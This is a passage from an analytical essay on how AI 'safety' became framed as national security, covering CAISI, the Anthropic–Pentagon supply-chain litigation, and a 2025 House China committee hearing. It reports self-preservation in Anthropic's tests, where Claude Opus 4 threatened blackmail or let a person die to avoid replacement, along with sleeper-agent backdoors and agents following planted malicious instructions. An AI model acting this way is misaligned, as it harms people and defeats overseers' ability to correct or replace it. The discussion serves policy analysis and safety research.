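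Lutnick still gave the centre a national-security job. He wanted it to test for demonstrable risks, such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, and check foreign AI for backdoors and malign influence. Its stated remit no longer included public safety or individual rights, and loss of human control wasn't on the new list.

CAISI soon produced the kind of work a China hawk would want. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It found that they performed worse than the best American models and repeated Chinese government narratives more often. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

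Some of the alignment researchers' concerns survived in CAISI's work on computer security. In January 2026 CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents, and its list of threats included models that pursue misaligned goals even though nobody has tampered with them. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had also given the centre a part in a research programme on AI control and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). But loss of human control dropped out of the centre's headline remit and became a smaller part of making agents secure, so the change was larger in the United States than in Britain.

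### Did the new words narrow the field?

In a commentary published on the day of Kyle's announcement, the Center for AI Policy said it expected the British institute to limit itself to harms with "a clear perpetrator". It feared this would leave out AI that fails on its own while helping to run a water system, a power grid or a financial market. The centre compared this to worrying only about who is flying an aeroplane and not whether it is safe.

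This was mostly wrong as a forecast about Britain. It was more accurate about Washington, where the new remit focused on attackers and foreign systems. The centre didn't want to waste time on names and would have accepted an "American AI Security Institute", so long as the institute kept working on both misuse and technical faults.

The AI Now Institute was less worried that the British government would neglect faulty AI than that it would give faulty AI to the armed forces. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticises the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory because the partnership points towards military use of models that hackers can exploit.

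Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) develop that worry in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which is mainly about AI companies and "AI safety" organisations. They start from nuclear engineering. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power, argued that engineers can measure a risk but society has to decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in daily life. Engineers then have a fixed threshold to design for, and the public can object if a design misses it.

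Nobody has agreed on such a threshold for AI. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, companies and AI safety groups have filled the gap, using an arms race with China and "speculative 'existential' risks" to justify adopting AI quickly. They call the result "safety revisionism". Terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" stand for demanding checks in the fields they come from, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have kept the terms but loosened the checks. They also appeal to the hawks' own goal of staying ahead of China, arguing that an army that rushes to adopt unreliable, easily hacked models may lose ground.

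This criticism applies to a company that cites China while selling an unproven model to the military. It applies much less to alignment researchers who want development to slow down, since they also want stricter thresholds. Khlaaf and Myers West regard talk of existential risk as a distraction from ordinary engineering, and many alignment researchers would disagree. But both groups could oppose the same deployment because nobody has shown that the system is reliable enough.

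Defenders of the new vocabulary reply that it gave the same research political protection. The Center for AI Policy noted that some people had come to think "AI safety" included emotional harm, a highly partisan subject. A government could more easily pay for alignment research if that research was considered part of national security.

The British record is consistent with this, because money for alignment arrived after the renaming, but it is equally consistent with Hogarth's simpler account that the institute had always been about security. Neither he nor Kyle presented the name as a way to protect unpopular research. In the United States the institution survived with a narrower remit, so any protection was partial. Calling AI research national security also has a drawback, because it gives defence officials more say over what counts as a threat. In 2026 they labelled one of the companies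 best known for alignment research a threat.

### When a safeguard became a security risk

Anthropic had been a trusted supplier. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin writes that defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The company passed an 18-month vetting process for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

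That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, a concern about faults that would make sense to a nuclear engineer. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law was never written to address. This second objection is about what a government should be allowed to do, so it would apply even if Claude worked perfectly.

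On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin found these threats hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

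Anthropic refused. President Trump called it "some out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Both men saw an American company, rather than China or a disobedient AI, as the threat to the government's control.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's justification, did raise technical dangers. He warned that the military would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. Lin found no evidence for this. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before use. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude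 was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the company didn't meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. She noted that Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" the day after the formal designation, which she took as evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage. Agencies also kept working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

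Hegseth had used two laws, however, and a different court had to review the second. The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to the product | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, add malicious functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
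| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped government users from getting some tasks done. (The government's lawyers often cited a case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had been using the commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic helped to fix the problem.)

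Much of the appeal depended on how the court read two ordinary verbs. Kappler's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under these definitions, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model, and denies the Pentagon a function whenever that training makes Claude refuse. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It didn't matter that Anthropic had no remote off switch, because the company shapes each new version and the Pentagon can't rely on old models that stay "trapped in amber".

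Developers see the same ability to influence a model as a safeguard, because they couldn't align the model without it. The D.C. Circuit's opinion describes how Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written set of principles. But training a model to refuse is a safeguard only for people who agree with the refusal, and a commander who wants the task done sees it as an obstacle that somebody else put there.

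The judges were also troubled by what the model might do on its own. At the hearing in May, Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. An alignment researcher would recognise both concerns, but they are about safety and apply to every large AI model. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her warning of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

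The best case for the Pentagon also depends on trust. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, objects to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Officers do need to know before an operation whether their software will do what they ask, and Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, thinks Lin gave this too little weight. But Lin had agreed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, so it could have stopped buying Claude without declaring Anthropic a risk to national security.

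Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling. She noted that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant subversion by deceit, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that on the majority's reading, a contractor that enforces such limits becomes "not only a risk but a certainty", and whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. Kappler, whose trade association supported Anthropic in court, adds that Congress wrote the 2018 law to protect against foreign cyber espionage.

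Some national-security veterans sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting the company. So did former defense secretary Leon Panetta, jointly with IST, the think tank behind the warning levels for loss of control.

Amodei and Michael disagreed about who should decide how the military uses AI. They didn't misunderstand each other, since they had exchanged emails and draft contracts for three months and each knew what the other wanted. The broad legal meaning of "security" mattered because it gave Michael's side a way to act against Anthropic. Anthropic won under the law that requires an adversary but lost under the law that covers "any person". The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition.

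The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

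## What happened when both meanings met in one hearing?

On 25 June 2025 the House China committee held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (House Select Committee on China, 2025) announced that the hearing would examine how America could "outpace authoritarian regimes" in AI, which is a hawk's question. But two of the three witnesses also came to warn about AI that people can't control. They were Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network. The third, Thomas Mahnken, ran the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank.

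In the official transcript of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), no politician takes "loss of control" to mean theft. Members seem to have understood the phrase, but several drew conclusions about beating China that the warnings didn't support.

### How speakers used "control"

At this hearing, "control" usually meant export controls. Speakers also used it for the CCP's power over Chinese people, human power over AI systems, and the running of data centres.

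| Sense | Who controls what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Washington controls where chips and models go | Clark: "We must control the flow of compute to the PRC" |
| Authoritarian | The CCP controls people in China | Mahnken expects AI to "bolster their control over Chinese society" |
| Human | People control AI systems | Krishnamoorthi: "broken loose from human control" |
| Corporate | A company, rather than a foreign government, runs the data centres | Probably Beall: "under American hyperscaler control" |

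(A hyperscaler is a very large cloud-computing company, such as Amazon or Microsoft.)

In the last example, Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked Beall whether building data centres abroad would help other countries become the AI experts. The answer, which begins "Yes, sir", appears under Johnson's name in the transcript but is almost certainly Beall's. Beall argued that an American company running a data centre abroad is less of a worry than "local national control".

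The exact phrases "lose control" and "loss of control" occur only four times. Beall and Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, each used them twice, always about AI systems escaping the people in charge of them. Members talked about stealing, smuggling and copying when they feared theft, and about losing the race when they feared falling behind.

Clark was less consistent with "safety and security", which he used both for who gets the chips and for what the models do. The chairman, John Moolenaar, asked him how America could sell AI infrastructure around the world while keeping chips from China. Clark wanted foreign data centres to have enough "safety and security" to show that "we are not accidentally selling compute to our rivals". In his opening statement, he had asked the government to invest in "safety and security" by testing AI models, including for behaviour that nobody intended.

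Beall's care about vocabulary didn't prevent a mismatch either. He thanked Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, for saying "weaponize" instead of "misuse", so that people "know exactly what we are talking about". Hinson had accused the CCP of stealing American innovation to weaponize it "against U.S. industry", which seems to include ordinary commercial copying. Beall had used "weaponization" for a danger that the government should test AI models for, and testing a model wouldn't show whether a Chinese company was about to copy it.

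### Krishnamoorthi's *Matrix* clip

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the committee's senior Democrat, opened with posters and videos. He showed a stroke patient whom American AI had helped to speak again, a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents, and a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. Then he played a clip that he said was from *The Matrix*. He told members that it showed the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control", and he called the army a form of AGI.

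He then immediately said that "China is making an all-out push to dominate AGI" and that AGI or China (the grammar allows either reading) would "inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". He told Congress to treat "the nightmare scenario" as a wake-up call.

By then Krishnamoorthi had described two different dangers. In the clip, as he explained it, nobody is in charge of the machines. His warning about China only makes sense if Beijing is in charge of them, since it couldn't use them to dominate otherwise. He didn't connect the two, though someone could, perhaps by arguing that a government rushing to dominate AGI is more likely to lose control of it.

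Krishnamoorthi did come back to the first nightmare. Within a minute he said of both American and Chinese AI that "it should not be released until we know it is safe". He also announced a bill, the AGI Safety Act, to require AGI "to be aligned with human values". Later he asked Clark about an experiment in which an AI called Alex could let a man called Kyle die to avoid being replaced by another model. Clark talked about "edge-case scenarios" until Krishnamoorthi got him to confirm that Alex had chosen to save itself. China didn't come up in this exchange. So although Krishnamoorthi had skipped a step in his reasoning, his remedy covered AI from any country.

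Clark told Krishnamoorthi that DeepSeek "tests for alignment with CCP doctrine" and does no safety work beyond that. He was using "alignment" in the political sense, which concerns whose values a model follows. Krishnamoorthi's bill also depends on the technical sense, since a law requiring AGI to be aligned with human values only works if someone knows how to align AGI with any set of values.

### Beall's two races

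Beall told the committee that America was in two races with China. In the first, the two countries use AI to compete for an economic, military and geopolitical edge. He called this "the ancient game of great power politics played with new pieces" and thought America could win it. The second race is towards superintelligence. Beall described it as "humanity against time", and China isn't really the opponent. In his written testimony he compared this race to the Cuban missile crisis, which both superpowers survived by stepping back.

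His plan had three parts: "protect, promote, and prepare". Protecting meant keeping American chips and models away from the Chinese military. Promoting meant getting American AI to soldiers, intelligence officers and allies faster, with less regulation. Those two parts were for the first race. To prepare for the second, the government would measure how dangerous AI was becoming and, if necessary, talk to Beijing about superintelligence while competing on everything else.

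What Beall wrote differs from what he said aloud, and the differences affect what members could have taken from him.

| | Written testimony | Spoken testimony |
|---|---|---|
| What follows if any nation builds superintelligence | Perhaps "an existential crisis" | Perhaps "a crisis" |
| When such systems are dangerous | "in the wrong hands or without guardrails" | "in the wrong hands and without guardrails" |
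| Losing control | No use of the word "control" | Systems "that human beings may lose control of" |
| Whether anyone can win the second race | It "cannot be won – only survived" | No mention |
| Talks with China | A narrow dialogue, and perhaps a treaty | A narrow dialogue if uncontrollable systems look imminent |
| Testing | No mention | A classified programme to measure "loss of control risk and weaponization risk" |

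The spoken version is much more explicit about control, and its proposal for tests treats loss of control and weaponization as separate risks. But Beall left out his most important sentence, so members who listened without reading learned that people might lose control of superintelligence, but not that he thought nobody could win the race to build it. Near the start, they also heard him promise to explain what Congress must do "to assure American victory". The change from "or" to "and" could suggest that superintelligence would be fine in the right hands, though it may only have been a slip of the tongue.

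A harder problem for Beall's argument is that both races involve the same companies, chips and models. A company that wants to win the first race has to keep building more capable systems, and Clark expected this to produce what he called "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027. Congress can't speed up one race and take care in the other unless somebody knows where the first turns into the second.

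Beall gave parts of an answer during the morning, but nobody asked him to put them together. He said his tests would show how close the danger was. When Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked about regulation, Beall replied that each country's "relative velocity" mattered as well as its absolute speed. On this view, America could adopt federal guardrails and keep its lead if Washington also slowed China down. In reply to a later question, he said where he would draw a red line.

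### "We have got to win"

Johnson suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He then told Beall, "You noted that if we lose this race, it could trigger a global crisis," and concluded, "We have got to win."

Beall had warned of a crisis "If any Nation today develops ASI, particularly a hostile Nation like the PRC" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Johnson left out "any Nation", and so omitted the possibility that America could win the race and still face the crisis. He also said Beall had called this "the most important national security challenge of our time". Beall had used similar words about keeping smuggled chips out of China, calling it "perhaps one of the most critical national security issues".

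Still, Johnson was repeating half of Beall's warning, since both versions of Beall's testimony single out hostile nations. He may also have been thinking of the commercial race, which Beall did recommend winning. Beall didn't correct him, and answered the question Johnson had asked, which was about data centres.

Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, went further than Johnson. He wanted America to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, because "the first country to reach ASI will likely emerge as the superpower" and set the rules for everyone else. Torres and Beall were talking about the same technology but disagreed about what happens to whoever builds it first, so defining "superintelligence" more carefully wouldn't have helped. An argument between them might have helped, but Torres asked Clark, not Beall, about the Manhattan Project. Clark objected only that private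 companies, rather than the government, had built the most advanced AI.

### Claude's blackmail and Chinese models

Before the hearing, Clark told Semafor that America had "a whole pile of other work" to do besides winning (*Beating China in AI is half the battle*, 2025). In his opening statement, he separated the risk that people misuse AI from the risk that AI systems do things their creators never intended.

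To illustrate the second risk, Clark cited one of Anthropic's own tests. Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. It could read emails implying that the company would soon replace it, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some scenarios Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly in tests, though Anthropic had not yet seen this in the real world. He added, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China."

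Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, later returned to the test. He was disturbed that his own computer might turn on him and use his banking data. "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" he asked. Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies do this kind of research and publish it. Clark then suggested studying Chinese models for the same behaviour, since "you won't know about it if it occurs in Chinese models".

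Dunn asked whether a Chinese AI could behave one way for six months and then change. Clark said yes, because Anthropic had shown that someone can build a "sleeper agent" into a model, so that it seems fine until a trigger word sets it off. Clark said one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to check a model for this.

In two answers Clark, the witness from the American company, had moved the conversation from an American model to Chinese ones. The danger under discussion had also changed from a matter of safety to a matter of security. Claude's blackmail was a fault, because nobody told it to blackmail anyone, whereas a sleeper agent that somebody planted in a Chinese model would be sabotage.

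Clark did have a reason for bringing up China. Outsiders can only work on a flaw they have heard about, and *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) points out that DeepSeek had published no policy requiring it to test for dangerous behaviour. But publishing a flaw doesn't fix it, and "manage" was a strong word for what Anthropic had done so far. Clark's figures also concern the other risk, misuse. DeepSeek's updated R1 model refused to answer 4 of 24 questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 13 and 12. He gave no comparable figures for blackmail or other unintended behaviour. He conceded that some risks are "difficult to test for" and concluded that people need to trust the developers.

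"I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. He then asked Mahnken what red lines America should watch for "in the Chinese AI world". Mahnken had given no hint in his prepared statement that he worried about human control of AI. In *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, Mahnken (2025) says America could fail in two ways, by slowing down out of fear or by letting China steal its innovations and data. But he told Dunn that the Chinese military treats war as a science with perfect answers, and might "let the algorithms do the deciding for them". He later added that misplaced faith in AI could get China into a war. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, agreed and said that America faced the same challenge. Both men worried about people giving up too much control to machines, which is close to what Bengio calls passive loss of control.

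### Moran's red line

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, described how modern AI works better than any other member did. He explained that programmers no longer write each rule a system follows, because the system effectively writes its own. He expected AI to do its own research soon, and to solve problems "in ways sometimes that we can't control", which an alignment researcher could also have said.

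But his question was about China. He asked how America could make the most of automated AI research "while ensuring the Chinese AI systems do not generate the same capabilities". Clark replied that if an AI occasionally tries to blackmail you, you wouldn't want it to design its own successor. So you have to work on safety, he said, "or else, you will lose the race". This argument presents loss of human control as one more way to lose to China. It was probably a good way to reach this committee, but it gives no reason for caution to anyone who thinks skipping the safety work would win the race sooner.

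Moran then asked Beall for the red line "where we cannot allow the Chinese to crossover". Beall began by saying that AI systems "are not really built" but "grown". He said a system that could "take control of its own destiny and build itself and build its successors" had reached "the very clear red line in which the danger starts". He wanted the US government to test for this ability.

Moran said, "I absolutely agree." The red line reminded him of when America established itself as a superpower. "We have to win this race, as was stated earlier," he said.

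This exchange is the hearing's clearest example of apparent agreement. Moran had asked for a line that China must not cross, and Beall described one that is dangerous for any laboratory to cross, including an American one. If the race is to automate AI research, the country that wins it will be the first to cross Beall's line.

Clark's written testimony also suggests, from a single test, that American AI was closer to the line than Chinese AI at the time. Anthropic had measured how much various models could speed up the training of another AI model. The median speed-up was 8.5% for DeepSeek's updated R1 and 200% for Claude Opus 4, compared with 400% for an experienced human engineer.

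It is hard to say how far the two men misunderstood each other. Moran was running out of time, and Beall had accepted a question about the Chinese without objecting to it. Moran had just said that such systems might do things "we can't control", so he knew about the danger. He may have thought America would handle it more carefully than China, which is a defensible position but differs from the one Beall had given him.

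### Tokuda's unanswered question

Tokuda called the AI race "a race for control and governance", and went on to say that power lies in being able to use AI safely, with "strong oversight and accountability". She had also noted that people still struggled to manage existing systems, which were probably the simplest they would ever have to deal with. Without that context, her phrase could mean a race with China to control AI.

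She asked whether America should worry about China or Russia losing control of their advanced systems, and whether that could have global consequences even if America managed its own systems well. Finally, she asked whether "loss of control by any nation-state, including our own" might leave every country facing an AI that acted for itself.

These questions were closer to Beall's second race than anything else a member said. In them, the danger could come from America as well as China, so winning the race wouldn't protect anyone.

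Tokuda had run out of time, so she asked the witnesses to reply for the record, and Moolenaar approved the request. The next line in the transcript is "The information follows", with nothing under it. Clark sent the committee written answers on 10 September, but *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025) contains replies only to Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat whom the transcript doesn't list as present. Beall and Mahnken don't appear to have published any written answers, and it isn't clear whether anyone sent them Tokuda's questions.

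Clark's reply to Moulton suggests how a written answer to Tokuda might have gone. At the hearing, Moulton had called for something like a Geneva Convention on the extreme uses of AI, adding that "The concern is China". Beall started to list what it should cover, but reached superintelligence just as the time ran out. In his written reply, Clark recommended human involvement in high-risk decisions. Moulton had also asked how America could establish such norms, and Clark's first suggestion was stricter export controls, to preserve America's "bargaining position".

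### How observers read the hearing

People who worry about AGI were impressed. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, called it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quoted him at length in *Congress Asks Better Questions* but was less enthusiastic. He found most of the talk "orchestrated rhetoric" about democracy and winning, with some excellent questions in between. He liked Beall's idea of two races, though he thought only the second really counts and that everyone loses it by default. He was frustrated that Clark's answer to Dunn "doesn't actually explain why you shouldn't worry".

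The transcript fits Mowshowitz's reading best. Four of the fourteen members who spoke (Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Tokuda and Moran) clearly raised the possibility of AI acting outside human direction. That may well have been a record, as Wildeford thought. But all four also talked about Chinese AI, and only Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda said outright that American AI could be dangerous in the same way. The other ten spent their time on chips, energy, jobs, theft, regulation and winning.

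Selective quotation made the hearing seem more about beating China, or more about controlling AI, than it was. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* includes among its "eye-popping excerpts" Johnson's remark that anybody who doesn't feel urgency "is not paying attention". The excerpt ends a few sentences before he says "We have got to win." Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the piece, does acknowledge that the hearing was mostly about beating China.

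Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* has the opposite gap, because it never mentions loss of control. It quotes Krishnamoorthi on China's push to dominate AGI and on the "nightmare scenario" but leaves out the *Matrix* clip he had just shown, so readers would naturally take the nightmare to be Chinese surveillance.

Fox Business had grounds for its headline about safety and speed. Johnson called them "conflicting values", and Mahnken agreed that too much emphasis on safety could slow America down. Clark disagreed, arguing that seat belts and airbags had helped sell cars and that for AI "we do not see there being a tradeoff here". But when Ro Khanna asked whether some high-risk AI should need mandatory outside checks, Clark said that the question showed the difficulty of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible", and that it was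 too early to decide. The car comparison also covers only part of what Clark had warned about, because a superintelligence that nobody controls would endanger people who had never bought it, whereas airbags protect people who buy the car.

Other reports kept to the hawks' subjects. The Independent covered Clark's call to keep advanced chips from China, and Budryk (2025) ran under the headline *House panel questions AI executives on China competition, export controls*. The newsletter Nimitz Tech did report Beall's second race, but described it as a race "to control artificial superintelligence", with catastrophe most likely "in hostile hands". Beall had mentioned hostile nations, but he never said that anyone could win control of superintelligence by reaching it first.

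In *You should update on how DC is talking about AI*, Abby Babby (2025) correctly understood Moran as warning both about automated AI research and about China achieving it. The post, written for people who explain AI policy in Washington, argued that policymakers "already know" AI is a big deal, so the next question was what America should do. Moran's exchange with Beall suggests this was too optimistic, because the two agreed that AI building its own successors was a very big deal but came away with different ideas of who had to stop.

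## How did reports and coalitions join the two concerns?

Since 2024, some widely read reports have treated rivalry with China and loss of human control as parts of one national-security problem, and some China hawks and alignment researchers have backed the same measures. They can do this without misunderstanding each other, because two people can knowingly want the same law for different reasons and both get what they wanted. The agreement between Moran and Beall about a red line was less sound, because they never settled who was supposed to stop at it.

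### Agreement without shared reasons

People can reach a sound agreement on a particular outcome, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, without resolving their philosophical differences. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". For example, people may agree to protect endangered species although one thinks we owe something to nature, another wants stable ecosystems and a third hopes that some obscure plant will turn out to be a medicine.

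One of Sunstein's examples is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. They couldn't agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness, and nobody had the evidence to work out how much crime each extra year in prison would deter. So they started from the average sentences that judges had been giving. Sunstein likes this solution because busy people with different values could all use it, and because anyone who loses such a decision loses only that decision. He also admits that the old averages may have contained ignorance and prejudice, so the members could have agreed on a bad rule.

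People can also agree on a principle but not on what it requires. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people still disagree about abortion. American legislators have often set up agencies by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety", which left officials outside the agreement to decide how wide the margin should be. "AI must stay under human control" and "America must secure its AI" are agreements of this type.

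*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes vague agreements on phrases like "freedom of speech" as crucial to making constitutions. Courts can usually decide what a constitutional phrase means when a dispute arises, but no court does this for terms used in a congressional hearing. Two members can therefore leave with different understandings of the same term and never find out.

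Charlotte Stix, who later led Apollo's study of loss of control, applied Sunstein's idea to AI with Matthijs Maas in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They wanted to reconcile researchers who worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, with researchers who worried about much more advanced systems. They thought this kind of agreement suited urgent practical problems when nobody could settle the underlying dispute soon. For instance, both camps could support more caution about publishing AI research, one because criminals could use it now and the other because of what later systems might do.

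Stix and Maas also drew on history, arguing that nanotechnology researchers lost a chance to influence policy when they quarrelled in public in the early 2000s. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals, which helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those defences.

Stix and Maas did not have China hawks in mind as partners. They urged haste partly because talk about AI seemed to be drifting towards "narratives of competition and 'arms races'", and another group might establish its own framing first. The two camps in their paper also shared the broad aim of responsible and ethical AI policy. A China hawk may want American AI development to speed up while an alignment researcher wants it to slow down. They can still agree on a particular measure, but they have fewer shared aims to rely on when it goes wrong.

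Stix and Maas list three ways the agreement can go wrong. It can be brittle, because nobody has worked out its limits and a new question may break it. It can come too early, with two groups settling on policy X when another month of argument would have led both to prefer policy Y. It can also be worded so loosely that it commits nobody to anything. They contrast "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" with a certification scheme that names the tests. They call the loose version a worst-of-both-worlds scenario, since it stops people arguing about principles without getting them any closer to a policy.

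Agreement between hawks and alignment researchers should last longest on a measure that each side would still support after hearing the other's reasons, and that officials can apply without asking what it was for. A rule that model weights must stay on computers with no internet connection meets these conditions fairly well, but a rule that only "trusted" people may see the weights doesn't, because somebody has to decide whom to trust and with what.

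### Four documents

The State Department commissioned the first of the four, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), from Gladstone AI, a four-person company, but didn't endorse it. Harris and colleagues spent thirteen months on the report and consulted more than 200 people. They name two catastrophic risks, weaponization and loss of control, and connect them by arguing that both grow as advanced AI spreads to more developers. To measure that spread, they propose an "AI breakout timeline", the time somebody would need to train a model from scratch that matches the current best. Their example rules aim to keep this at 18 months or more for a model as good as GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. A hawk would probably call those 18 months a lead, but Harris and colleagues want them to give officials time to react.

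The second document is the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. All twelve commissioners approved the report. The first of its 32 recommendations is that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would get authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of others in the queue. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the report, justifies this by arguing that whichever country leads in key technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor".

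*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists and AI systems that nobody controls. It proposes deterring reckless AI projects, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening the American economy and armed forces.

The last document is Yusuf Mahmood's April 2026 testimony to the House China committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. Mahmood spoke for the America First Policy Institute, the think tank that had backed the Pentagon against Anthropic. He puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones and attributes much of China's progress to theft and distillation.

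| Document | What needs controlling | Against whom or what | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues | Advanced AI and the supply chain behind it | People who would weaponize AI, and the AI itself | Export controls, a licensing agency, alignment research, an international agency |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Who gets AGI first | China | A government-funded AGI programme with priority for supplies |
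| Hendrycks and colleagues | Bids for AI dominance, advanced chips, dangerous models | Rival states, terrorists, uncontrolled AI | Threats of sabotage, chip tracking, secure weights, American chip factories |
| Mahmood | American models, trade secrets and training data | The CCP | Security rules for AI companies, a task force on distillation, more money for CAISI |

The commission's AGI programme reflects only the concern about rivalry with China. The recommendation doesn't mention testing AGI or keeping it under human control, and the verb "acquiring" makes AGI sound like something that does what its owner wants. If loss of control is a real danger, a crash programme with no safety conditions would make it worse.

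The commission also defines AGI ambiguously. It includes systems "as good as" people at all mental work, but then says they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues fairly took the proposal in the second sense and attacked it as a plan for a strategic monopoly. They imagine a compound staffed by top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese citizens, and place it in a desert, a detail the commission didn't include. They argue that satellites would easily spot the compound and that Beijing wouldn't wait passively for the result.

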